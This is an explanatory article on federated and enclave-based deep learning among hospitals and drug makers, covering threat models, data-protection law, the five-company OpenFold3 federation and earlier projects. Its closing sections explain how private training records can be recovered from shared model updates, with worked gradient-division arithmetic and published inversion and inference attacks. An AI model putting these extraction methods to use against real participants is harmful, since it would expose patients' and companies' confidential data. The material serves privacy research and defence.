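# Collaborative deep learning among data owners who do not trust each other: confidentiality, accountability and incentives

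## How several data owners train one model together

Collaborative deep learning lets several organisations train one neural network on all of their data without showing that data to each other. The usual candidates are hospitals, banks and rival drug makers, which hold records that would improve a common model but have legal or commercial reasons not to share them.

Three hospitals might want a model to flag early lung disease on chest scans. Hospital A, in a large city, has 5,000 scans that its radiologists have labelled as healthy or diseased. Hospital B has 3,000, and hospital C, a rural clinic, has 2,000. Medical privacy law prevents them from sharing the scans. They agree on one network design and one training goal, and hire a cloud company to run a server that coordinates the work. Depending on the layout, the computing happens on the hospitals' own machines or on a protected machine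 in the cloud. Each hospital then gets a full copy of the trained model, which it can run on new patients in its own building. No one is paid in the basic arrangement, so the model is each hospital's only reward. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) points out that every participant normally receives the same model, however much it contributed.

### What training does

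A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last layer outputs a probability for each diagnosis. Training finds the weights, and anyone who has the design and the weights has the whole model.

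To do that it needs a measure of error, the loss: a single number that is large when the network's answers are far from the radiologists' labels. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight goes up. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − α · ∂E/∂w

Here w is one weight, E is the loss, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.80, a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.75. Computing the slope over all 10,000 scans for every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a new small random batch of scans.

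The work splits between hospitals because of a plain fact about averages. The loss over all the scans is the average of the losses on single scans, so its gradient is the average of their gradients, and it makes no difference who works out which part. Suppose that for one weight the hospitals compute slopes of 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1 on their own scans. Weighting these by the number of scans gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.26, exactly the slope that one machine holding all 10,000 scans would have found. The hospitals can exchange slopes and keep the scans. (Practical systems let each hospital take many steps between exchanges, and then the match is only approximate.)

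More data helps, and more varied data also reduces overfitting. Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015) gives the example of a single clinic whose records are very alike. A network trained only on those records overfits, doing well on the clinic's own patients and badly on anyone else's. If hospital C has one old scanner and mostly elderly patients, its network may pick up the quirks of the scanner. Scans from A and B correct for that. Variety can also cause problems, because the hospitals may differ in how common the disease is, how the scans look, and even what label a given scan would get. If the radiologists at A and B would label the same scan differently, no single model can suit both.

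### Where the idea comes from

Cryptographers were working on how to compute a joint result from secret inputs in the early 1980s, and protocols for jointly learning simple models such as decision trees date back at least to 2000. Shokri and Shmatikov applied the idea to neural networks. In their system, each participant trains its own copy of the network on its own data, uploads a chosen fraction of its weight changes to a shared server, and downloads the latest values, which include the other participants' changes. They tested it on images of handwritten digits and house numbers, with 30, 90 and 150 simulated participants.

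The name "federated learning" came a year later, from McMahan and colleagues, who described "a loose federation of participating devices", mainly phones, under a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to cover any group of data owners that trains together under a coordinating server, keeps its raw data local and sends out only narrow updates meant for immediate aggregation. It separates "cross-device" training, on up to ten billion phones, from "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations. The difference matters for trust. Phones come and go, and the server cannot address any particular one. Organisations are almost always online and the server can identify each one, so they can sign contracts and answer questions about their data afterwards.

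In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) write that all participants receive the final model "as an incentive for contributing training data". They also list the problems this exchange leaves unsolved: data confidentiality, model accountability, privacy protection and the fairness of the incentives. Accountability here means being able to trace a fault in the final model back to the data and the party that caused it. The fairness question is whether hospital A, with 5,000 scans, should get no more than hospital C.

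### Two layouts

In the layout that people usually mean by federated learning, the scans never leave the hospitals. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) sets out the round, which for the three hospitals goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to A, B and C.
2. Each hospital trains that model for a while on its own scans.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, or just the changes. This is the model update.
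4. The server combines the three updates into one model, usually by averaging.
5. The server sends the combined model out again, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

In one variant, the hospitals exchange updates directly, without a server. Avent and colleagues point out that somebody must still choose the model and its settings and diagnose training failures. This is often an outsider. According to *DataGuard* (2026), a third party typically owns the training software because the job involves combining updates from independent owners, and existing frameworks require the owners to trust that software with access to sensitive data. The averaging also assumes that the hospitals hold the same kind of record about different patients. A bank and a shop that hold different information about the same customers need another scheme, in which they exchange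 intermediate results of the computation.

The other layout moves the data, but in encrypted form. Gu and colleagues' CalTrain system does this using an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the machine's owner. Before sending any secret, each hospital checks a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code is running in the enclave. This step is known as attestation. The hospital then sends its decryption key into the enclave over a secure channel. The scans travel encrypted and are decrypted only inside the enclave, where training proceeds much as it would on any pooled dataset. The participants release the labels unencrypted alongside the images, so the cloud company could count how many of hospital C's patients were ill.

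Researchers disagree about which layout is better. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lean towards the enclave. They argue that federated learning requires a lot of communication, produces a less accurate model than central training, and gives no assurance that the contributed data or the computation is genuine. An enclave can release only the trained model, with an attestation of who contributed and how the training ran. They concede that enclaves have recurring side-channel leaks, through such things as timing or memory access, and that some workloads run slowly in them.

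Avent and colleagues instead consider what an attacker gets if the protection fails. Breaking into an enclave full of raw scans exposes the scans, while breaking into one that only adds up model updates exposes much less. They therefore strongly prefer sending updates rather than scans, even to protected hardware. This is a good argument about leaks, but it leaves out how useful the pooled scans are when something in the model turns out to be wrong.

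Most organisations have adopted neither layout. Allen and colleagues report that these organisations pool their records in commercial clouds that comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, rely on access controls, encryption and data-use agreements, and trust the provider. The three hospitals' realistic alternative to either layout is therefore to pool their records under a contract.

### Who distrusts whom

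A security claim about such a system means little unless it specifies the adversary. The table adapts Avent and colleagues' list to the three hospitals and adds a row for collusion.

| Adversary | What it can see | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital | Every version of the joint model that it receives | Work out what its partners' data changed, or send false updates and bad records |
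| The server operator | Every update, unless encryption hides them | Reconstruct scans from updates, or tamper with the training |
| A colluding group | Everything its members see, combined | Subtract its own contributions from the total |
| Later users of the model | The model's answers, or its weights | Test whether a known patient was in the training data |

When the finished model goes only to the participants, the last row worries people less, and the other participants become the main concern.

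Cryptographers sort adversaries by behaviour as well as by position. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but stores and studies everything it sees. A malicious party may do anything. *SoK* (2024), a review of verifiable federated learning between organisations, adds an intermediate type, the forger, which may make up data but otherwise follows the protocol. Forgers matter here because a hospital could invent 1,000 scans and train on them exactly as agreed without breaking any rule that the protocol can check.

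Published systems are designed for different levels of bad behaviour. Shokri and Shmatikov thought it reasonable to assume that participants such as medical institutions would not actively cheat. Gu and colleagues planned for participants who poison their data on purpose, careless ones with mislabelled records, and honest ones whose machines an attacker has taken over. Gu and colleagues' assumptions look more realistic for hospitals, which have reputations to lose and little reason to sabotage a diagnostic tool but can still have wrong labels or hacked computers. Rival drug makers may have more reason to sabotage a shared model. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, acknowledges that it is generally hard to know in advance which assumption fits. A wrong guess can leave a system under-defended.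 In the same post, Mat Weldon of the Office for National Statistics adds that designing a new federated system is easier than attacking one to test it.

Small groups are especially exposed to collusion. Suppose the three hospitals use a protocol that hides each update and reveals only the sum. For one weight the sum is 0.6, hospital A sent 0.3 and hospital B sent −0.1. If A and B share their updates, they can subtract their combined 0.2 from the sum and learn that hospital C sent 0.4, without breaking any encryption. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that this works against any scheme that reveals a sum, but sets the case aside as hardly realistic when clients are many and scattered. Two of three hospitals could easily arrange it. *VFEFL* (2025), a recent design that allows for colluding cheats, therefore requires at least two honest participants. A group of two gains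 nothing from hiding updates behind a sum, since each member can subtract its own.

### Confidentiality and privacy

Confidentiality means that nobody sees the raw data or the intermediate values during training. Privacy means that nobody can infer facts about individual records from the released result. The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, using "input privacy" for methods that protect the updates and "output privacy" for methods that protect the trained model.

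The result of a computation can reveal private information even if the computation itself leaks nothing. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, use flawless cryptography to count their patients with a very rare disease, and the total is one. A and B each know that they have had no such patient. If they tell each other this, they can conclude that C has treated one.

A trained model contains far more information than a single count. Deep networks often memorise parts of their training data, and NIST describes attacks that recover training images from the weights alone. It concludes that trained models stay vulnerable "even when the training process is completely protected". Cryptography and enclaves therefore cannot ensure privacy by themselves. The standard way to protect the training data after the model is released is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one record can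 change the released model by much.

### Hidden data and a shared reward

Before training, an analyst with all 10,000 scans on one machine would throw out blurred images, look for labels that contradict each other, and check whether hospital C's scans resemble the rest. When each hospital keeps its own scans, nobody can check the full set this way. The European Union paper notes that this rules out comparing one source with another, checking the data as a whole, and often judging whether a source is credible. If the updates are also encrypted, a suspicious server operator can't inspect those either.

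The measures that keep data confidential also keep the model from being accountable, which Gu and colleagues call a paradox. Suppose the joint model starts clearing scans of patients who are plainly ill. Thousands of averaged steps have mixed the hospitals' contributions together, and no record links the error to a hospital, let alone to a scan. An enclave alone does not remove the problem, because only the owner ever sees the decrypted scans. Proofs help only partly. Avent and colleagues treat verifiability as a goal in its own right. It means that a party can prove it ran the agreed computation without revealing its data. Hospital C could prove that it trained correctly on 2,000 scans, but the proof would be just as valid if 400 of them were mislabeled.

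Each hospital receives a copy of the trained model as its reward for taking part. The model is computed from the hospitals' patient records, and every copy contains whatever the model has memorised from them, so partners may receive information about the scans that were hidden from them during training. Withholding the model would protect the patients but leave the hospitals with no reason to join. Adding enough noise to make the model safe to share can reduce the accuracy they joined to gain.

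## Why owners join, and what pooling has gained them

For hospitals, the main obstacle to sharing data is the law on patient records. In the United States, HIPAA lets a hospital use records for treatment, payment and its own operations. Research generally requires each patient's permission, a waiver from a review board, or data stripped of identifying details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category that may be processed only with a justification from a short list. Both laws allow some sharing, but each new partner means another agreement and another copy of the data that someone could steal. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation among the reasons much of biomedicine has no large central datasets.

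Drug makers' most useful data is often about molecules rather than people, so privacy law hardly applies to it, but companies guard it as a trade secret. A single record may show the three-dimensional structure of a compound that a company has made, attached to the protein it is meant to act on. A rival who saw it would learn which disease mechanism the company is pursuing and roughly how far it has got. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so companies are cautious about even well-meant exchanges. Contracts can add limits, for example when a company produced the data with a partner who has a say in its use.

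Keeping each owner's records on its own systems deals with much of this, but every participant still helps its competitors get a better model. A company therefore joins only if it expects its own gain to justify that help. When AbbVie joined the project described below, John Karanicolas, its head of computational drug discovery, presented the benefit as a hypothesis to explore. Apheris' *AI Drug Discovery* quotes him as expecting the companies' internal datasets to be "highly complementary".

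### What keeping data local settles in law

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, calls federated learning promising in *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) because leaving raw data at its source mitigates privacy risks. Keeping the data there does not exempt the training from data-protection law.

Suppose the three hospitals with the chest scans are in the EU. Hospital A no longer has to justify giving its patients' scans to B and C, and there is no central store of scans that could be breached. But training on the scans still counts as processing personal data under the GDPR. Hospital A collected them to treat people, so it needs a legal basis for using them to build a model, as well as one of the special justifications required for health data. If the three hospitals decide together what the model is for and how to train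 it, they will probably count as joint controllers, and must then agree which of them is responsible for each duty to patients.

Model updates are also personal data if someone could reasonably trace them back to a patient, which depends on the attack and on the protections in place. The same goes for the finished model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data, so hospitals that use federated learning still need legal advice.

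### Five drug makers and one protein model

The most striking commercial results so far come from the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, a group of nine drug companies. Apheris, a Berlin company, runs the network and supplies the software. Most of the published figures come from Apheris, which has a commercial interest in the results.

The network works on co-folding models, which predict the joint three-dimensional shape of a protein and a molecule bound to it (a ligand). This shape matters because most drugs work by binding to a protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is the best-known co-folding model, and OpenFold3, from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, is an open counterpart.

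Such models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, of which only about 10,600, a little over 4%, contain an approved or investigational drug. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* puts the share with drug-like molecules at about 2%, so the count depends on the definition. Drug companies have been solving structures of this kind for decades. Their private holdings may exceed the whole public archive, according to industry estimates cited in *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese-language NetEase article that draws on a *Nature* news report.

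The shortage is easy to miss in benchmark scores. On public tests, the leading co-folding models place more than 75% of ligands within two ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). They do much worse on unfamiliar targets. NetEase describes a 2025 experiment in which University of Basel researchers altered protein–ligand pairs in ways that should matter physically, but the models' predictions barely changed. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had largely memorised their training data.

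AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the first to commit private structures, in March 2025. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda followed that October, with data from several thousand structures, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025). The five companies then fine-tuned a preview version of OpenFold3, continuing its training on their own data.

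### How they ran the training

Before training could start, each company's security staff had to vet the software and install it inside the company's own computing environment. The companies' data files also differed in format, naming and annotation, and NetEase calls reconciling them the hardest part of the project.

Because no engineer could open all the files and fix them, the companies agreed on a common format and on quality thresholds, and each one checked its own structures against them, as Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains. When something didn't fit, the scientists discussed the problem without showing each other the data. They also agreed on a blind method of dividing structures between training and testing, to keep one company's test cases out of another's training set.

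The companies trained by federated averaging. Each had 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, 80 in all, running for close to a month. After every ten local steps, each company sent an update of roughly two gigabytes to a central aggregator, which combined the five updates and returned the result. Nobody could start the next round until the slowest company had finished. In an example from Apheris, one company takes 24 seconds longer than the others each round, which delays everyone by 40 minutes over 100 rounds and by more than three hours over 500.

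The engineers accepted this because otherwise fast companies would have sent more updates than slow ones and tilted the model towards their own data. A company that wasn't ready when a cycle began had to wait for the next.

The computing probably cost each company far less than staff time, security reviews and contract negotiations. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* prices a separate 20-hour run on one H100 at under $100, or less than $5 an hour. At that rate, a month on 16 processors would cost each company under $60,000. Apheris stresses that the project took less than ten weeks, which one of its pages counts from when the companies signed their contracts. About eighteen months passed between AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson's announcement and *Nature*'s report on the results in September 2026.

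### What the joint model gained

According to Apheris' *AbbVie, J&J to add proprietary data to AI protein model*, the companies contributed 20,167 structures for training and held back 1,056 others for testing. Adding the training structures to the 10,600 public structures that contain drugs roughly triples the supply of relevant training data.

The test used two measures. The first compares the predicted and real distances between neighbouring atoms at the contact surface between protein and ligand. A prediction passes if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. The second lines up the predicted binding pocket with the real one and measures how far the ligand's atoms are from their true positions. A prediction passes if the typical error is no more than two ångströms.

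| Model | High-quality interfaces | Correct ligand poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 preview, before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average of the public models tested | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the strongest public model tested | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| Joint model of the five companies | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The average for public models comes from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, and the Boltz-2 figures come from NetEase. On 1,056 structures, the increase from 28.9% to 46.8% means about 190 more ligands placed correctly, though the best model in the comparison still misplaced more than half of the ligands.

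Some of the joint model's improvement could have come from newer public structures that the original OpenFold3 had not seen. To check, the team fine-tuned a second copy of OpenFold3 on the same public data, up to November 2025, but without the private structures. NetEase reports that this control model did markedly worse than the joint one, which is good evidence that the private structures mattered. The joint model also improved at predicting contacts between proteins, although nobody had trained it for that. On 443 complexes made of several proteins, the share of well-predicted protein–protein contacts rose from around 40% for public reference models to 62.6%.

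A company deciding whether to join needs a different comparison, because it could fine-tune OpenFold3 on its own structures and share nothing. Apheris states that the joint model beat every model fine-tuned on a single partner's data, but its summary doesn't give the margin. The margin matters because the test set gives the joint model an obvious advantage. Its structures come from all five companies, so a model tuned only on AbbVie's structures would be tested mostly on other companies' targets. AbbVie needs to know which model does better on its own next target, and an average over five companies doesn't show that. Each company can check for itself, since it received a model to compare with its in-house versions.

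Fine-tuning alone can work well when the goal is narrow. In a case study on Apheris' own site, scientists fine-tuned OpenFold3 on just ten structures of one human enzyme, phosphodiesterase 10. The original model had placed the ligand badly, but the tuned one recovered the correct position and did better on seventeen structures of the enzyme outside its training data. The run took 20 hours and cost under $100. Pooling seems most valuable for early work on unfamiliar targets, where a company has few structures of its own, and least valuable late in a project, when it has plenty. Apheris recommends that most organisations use both a broad model and a narrow one.

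The evidence has two other gaps. First, according to NetEase, the team had not yet tested the joint model on public benchmarks or against the newest rival systems, so outsiders can't tell how it compares overall. Second, models may be able to improve more on public data than the project's supporters suggest. In February 2026, Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads Boltz, told Callaway (2026) that he did not think private data had been essential to the strong results of another closed system, from Isomorphic Labs, and that the data already available still left plenty of room for improvement. By September Corso was also reporting clear improvements from Boltz's own work on drug companies' private data, which is compatible with his earlier view. Still, the joint model's lead of about ten points is over one public model, Boltz-2, at one date.

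Apheris also holds that the companies lost nothing by federating. Its *Co-Folding AI* describes trials with OpenFold3 and an earlier Boltz model in which federated training, with the right setup, matched training on pooled data. Allen and colleagues, though, list lower accuracy among the standard drawbacks of federated learning. Both can be right, because frequent averaging (every ten steps in this case) keeps the copies of the model close together, and five companies with dedicated hardware can do this more easily than most groups.

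### Who gets the model

The network's members choose which projects to join and receive the model from each project they take part in. Apheris describes contracts that separate what each company brought to the project from what the project creates, and that give the participating members ownership of the new model's weights. Each company also sets the rules for which computations may run on its data. Members may have to pay for computing, licensing and sponsored research.

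A company outside an Apheris network can buy the software, but it has to start fine-tuning from a public model, while network members can start from the jointly trained one. Before releasing the joint model to members, the team attacked it to see whether it revealed training data and found no usable leak, though how far such tests can be trusted is a separate question.

Several of the companies signed up again, which is the clearest sign that they think they gained. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are founding members of the follow-up project, AISB Bind, along with AstraZeneca, which is new. Astex and Takeda are not founding members. The new model will predict how tightly a small molecule binds to its target, which chemists need to know when they screen large collections of candidate compounds and refine the best ones.

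AISB Bind will train on three types of data: structures, measurements of binding strength and potency, and results from high-throughput screening, in which robots test huge numbers of compounds quickly and roughly. Each partner again keeps its own data in-house. The project is riskier in one respect, because companies measure binding in different ways and potency readings are less standardized than structures.

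Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform, launched in September 2025, offers 18 models trained on proprietary data that the pharmaceutical company values at $1 billion. Small biotechnology companies that qualify can use the models for free in return for contributing data, NetEase reports. Lilly supplies most of the value, so the question of whether equal partners get equal shares hardly comes up.

### Earlier federations: MELLODDY and the brain-tumour sites

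From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, took part in MELLODDY, a project funded by the EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative. They jointly trained fairly small neural networks to predict a compound's biological activity from its fingerprint, a list of its chemical features. The companies shared the body of the network, but each kept its own output layers private so that no partner could see what another was testing for.

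MELLODDY covered more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules, according to results that Wouter Heyndrickx and colleagues published in 2023. All ten companies improved on their own models, on average across each company's prediction tasks. The gains levelled off as the companies added more data, and they were markedly larger for some types of test, such as safety panels and the body's handling of a drug, than for others. According to NetEase, the general view in the industry was that MELLODDY proved the method could work but that the improvement was small.

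NetEase credits the larger gains of the OpenFold3 project to a better base model, more mature engineering and better federated algorithms. The kind of data probably mattered too. A large drug company already has millions of activity measurements, so it may learn little from another company's. Structures of drugs bound to proteins are scarce everywhere, so a few thousand more from each partner help considerably.

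Hospitals have federated on a larger scale. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS) joined 71 sites on six continents to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive and fairly rare brain cancer, on MRI scans. Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported in 2022 that the sites used scans from 6,314 patients. The joint model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would aim to remove, and 23% better at outlining the tumour's full extent.

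These are large gains for a rare disease, where no single hospital sees many cases. They are slightly inflated because the baseline model was trained on a small public dataset. A big cancer centre with hundreds of its own patients might have started from a better model and gained less.

### When pooling helps little

BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) distinguishes data that is scattered across companies from experiments that too few people have ever run. Federated learning can help only with the first problem. The article's examples of the second are experiments on how drugs move through a living body and whether they work in patients. If each of ten companies has a handful of such results, a model trained on all of them still has very little data to learn from.

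Differences between owners' data are another common reason for weak results. Aligning file formats took the OpenFold3 partners much effort, even though a protein structure means the same thing in every company. Hospitals may also disagree about what the labels should be. Boutros warns that federated learning can bring unexpected imbalances in accuracy, so a joint model can be more accurate on average but less accurate for some of the people it serves. If hospital C's rural patients differ from the other hospitals' patients, C could contribute 2,000 scans and receive a model that works less well for them than C's own model.

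Coordination can also delay a project for reasons unrelated to the model. In the OpenFold3 project, one unready computer system could halt a training cycle for all five companies. Before the full run, Apheris' engineers had to find and fix a memory leak in Nvidia's open-source federated-learning software that could have stopped the run. The five companies, which were rich and had a dedicated contractor, stayed on schedule, but three hospitals sharing one part-time data engineer might not.

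For protein structures, an alternative to private pooling is to produce new data and share it with everyone. OpenBind, a British-led project with government funding, aims to produce more than 500,000 protein–ligand structures within five years and publish them all. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* announces the project's first dataset and a freely available model, released in August 2026. If OpenBind meets its goal, it will publish about 25 times as many structures as the five companies trained on. The companies' lead over the public models would then probably shrink, unless their private structures cover targets that OpenBind doesn't.

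## Training by exchanging model updates, and what the updates reveal

The five drug makers that tuned OpenFold3 each sent about two gigabytes after every ten training steps. A party can choose to send its whole update or a small part of it, and to send after every step or after hundreds. Two early systems show how each choice affects accuracy. The choices also affect privacy, because a party calculates its update from private records, and whoever receives the update can sometimes recover those records from it.

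### Sending a small part of the update

Selective sharing, as Shokri and Shmatikov designed it, repeats five steps for each party:

1. The party downloads some or all of the shared weights from the server and overwrites its own with them. If it takes only some, it takes those that have had the most updates.
2. It trains for one full pass over its own records.
3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Each difference shows which way, and how far, its data pulled that weight.
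4. It picks a fraction of the differences, such as the largest tenth, trims extreme values and uploads them.
5. The server adds each uploaded difference to the matching shared weight.

The parties can take turns or work without any schedule. The method relies on the fact that a few weights move a lot in any stretch of training while most barely move, so dropping the small changes should cost little. With a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, Shokri and Shmatikov measured these accuracies:

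| Training | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| All data, every weight updated | 99.17% | 92.99% |
| All data, 10% of weights updated | 99.14% | 93.12% |
| All data, 1% updated | 98.71% | 89.86% |
| All data, 0.1% updated | 96.45% | 74.81% |
| One party alone with 1% of the data | 93.16% | 81.82% |

The paper's introduction presents the 10% and 1% results as those of collaborating parties, but the detailed results show that they came from a single learner that held all the data and updated selectively. For separate parties, Shokri and Shmatikov only plot curves. They report that sharing even 1% beat training alone, and that parties that took turns did almost as well as pooled training. The gap between training alone and training together is wide partly because each party had only 600 digits or 1,000 house numbers.

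They argued that this leaks little, since others see only a small part of each update, and they proposed adding random noise for extra protection. But the changes a party shares are the largest ones, which its records affected most, so withholding nine tenths of the numbers probably withholds much less than nine tenths of the information.

### Sending less often

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, changed how often the parties communicate. They had phones in mind, where uploading is slow and computing is nearly free. Averaging a single gradient from each party matches pooled training, but it uses up a whole exchange on one small movement. In federated averaging, each party takes many steps first and then sends back its new weights. The server averages them in proportion to the number of records:

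w = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + (n₃/n) · w₃

Here n₁ is the first party's number of records, n is the total, and w₁ is the first party's value for the weight after local training. The three hospitals combined their slopes in the same way, but this formula averages weights that each party has already updated many times.

Averaging whole networks can fail, because two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with very differently arranged weights. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two such networks performed badly, but when both began from the same starting point, the average performed better than either. Federated averaging meets this condition because every round begins from the current joint model.

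McMahan and colleagues split the MNIST digits at random among 100 simulated clients and trained with ten clients per round. Reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds when each client took one training step per round, but only 20 when each took about 300.

### When the parties' data differ

McMahan and colleagues then sorted the digits so that most clients held only two of the ten. Training with 300 steps per round took 229 rounds, compared with 483 for single steps, so the speed-up fell from about 31 times to about two. With five steps per round, training took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as with single steps.

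A made-up case with one weight shows the cause. Suppose hospital A's error is w²/2, hospital C's is 3(w − 1)²/2, and both count equally. A's error is lowest at w = 0 and C's at w = 1. Their combined error is lowest at 0.75, because C's error rises more steeply. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5, and every later round ends there too. If they exchange updates after every small step, the weight settles at 0.75.

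Differences between clients' data do not always hurt training this much. McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. Federated averaging cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a bigger gain than when the lines were shuffled among clients. They guessed that this was because some roles had a lot of text to learn from. Even on this task, very long local training could make the model stall or get worse.

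Hospitals with different patients therefore have a reason to exchange updates often. But frequent exchange weakens privacy, because each update then reflects fewer records and fewer training steps, which makes it easier to infer the records from the update.

### Dividing one gradient by another

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. They gave an exception in a footnote. If a model takes word counts as its input, the gradient is non-zero only for the words a user has typed, so it reveals which words those are.

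Ordinary layers can leak much more than a word list. Take a first layer that computes z = Wx + b, where x is the list of input values, W holds the weights, and b holds the biases, a constant that each neuron adds to its total. For neuron i,

z_i = W_i1 · x_1 + W_i2 · x_2 + … + b_i

Raising the weight W_ij slightly raises z_i by x_j times as much. Raising the bias b_i raises z_i by exactly the same amount. With L for the loss, the chain rule of calculus then gives

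∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂z_i) · x_j  and  ∂L/∂b_i = ∂L/∂z_i

The gradient of the loss L is ∂L/∂z_i · x_j for the weight and ∂L/∂z_i for the bias. A server that receives both can divide the first by the second to recover x_j, the private input.

Suppose a scan has only two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.7), and one neuron's bias gradient is −0.5. Its weight gradients are then −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10 and −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35. The server receives all three gradients and recovers the pixels by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient: −0.10 / −0.5 = 0.2 and −0.35 / −0.5 = 0.7. If the hospital takes a single training step and sends the changed weights instead of gradients, the division still works. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by 0.010 and 0.035 and the bias by 0.050, which give the same quotients. A real scan has many thousands of pixels, but each neuron in such a layer has one weight per pixel,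 so a single neuron is enough to recover the whole scan.

Stripping the hospital's name from the update would not help, because the content of the update is the scan.

Hospitals normally average gradients over a batch, which can prevent this division from recovering a scan. If the batch also contains a second scan, (0.9, 0.1), for which the same neuron's factor is 0.3, the averaged weight gradients are (−0.10 + 0.27)/2 = 0.085 and (−0.35 + 0.03)/2 = −0.16, and the averaged bias gradient is (−0.5 + 0.3)/2 = −0.1. Division now gives (−0.85, 1.6), which matches neither scan and isn't a possible pair of pixel values. Taking several local steps makes recovery harder still, because the update then sums gradients from intermediate models that the server never receives.

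Combining several scans in a batch does not always hide the individual scans. A neuron that turns negative totals into zero outputs zero for some scans, and those scans add nothing to its gradient. If only one scan in the batch activates the neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that scan exactly.

### The first attacks, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Perez-Cruz carried out the earliest well-known attack on collaborative deep learning, in which a malicious participant targeted another participant in Shokri and Shmatikov's design. The attacker trained a second network, a generator, to produce images that the current joint model assigned to a category for which only the victim had data. It then used those fakes in the joint training under a wrong label. When the victim's training corrected the mistake, it revealed more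 about the category. The attack produced recognisable digits, and faces from a set of 400 photographs of 40 people. Noise calibrated to hide single records stopped the attack only when there was so much of it that the model failed to learn.

This attack produces a typical member of a category, not a particular record. A typical handwritten 3 is no secret, but the privacy loss is serious when a category consists of one person's photographs. It is much less serious when the category consists of thousands of patients with the same diagnosis.

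In 2019 Shmatikov, one of the two designers of selective sharing, published an attack with Luca Melis, Congzheng Song and Emiliano De Cristofaro that infers facts unrelated to the model's task. The attacker saves successive versions of the joint model, subtracts each from the next, and removes its own contribution to get the others' combined update. It also computes updates from its own photographs, some with the property of interest and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. While the parties trained a model to distinguish men from women, the attacker could tell when a particular person first appeared in someone else's photographs. In data on visits to places, it could tell whether a given record was in a batch of 100, and 99% of its positive answers were right. By the same logic, hospital A might learn while training a lung-disease model with hospital B that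 B had begun to treat a new group of patients.

The third attack, by Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han, also in 2019, recovered the records themselves. The server starts with a random image and a random label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both until that gradient matches the one the party sent:

minimise ‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

Here x and y are the private image and label, and x′ and y′ are the server's guesses. The match took about 270 adjustments for one small colour image and about 2,700 for a batch of eight. Zhu and colleagues also found that dropping more than about a fifth of the gradient's entries spoiled the result, which supports selective sharing. But in 2023 Kai Yue and colleagues used a stronger method to recover images from thinned-out gradients, and concluded that thinning gives a false sense of security.

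### New results on images

According to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended these attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds, and to text. For large batches, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses the gap left by silent neurons to show that one exposed record can expose others.

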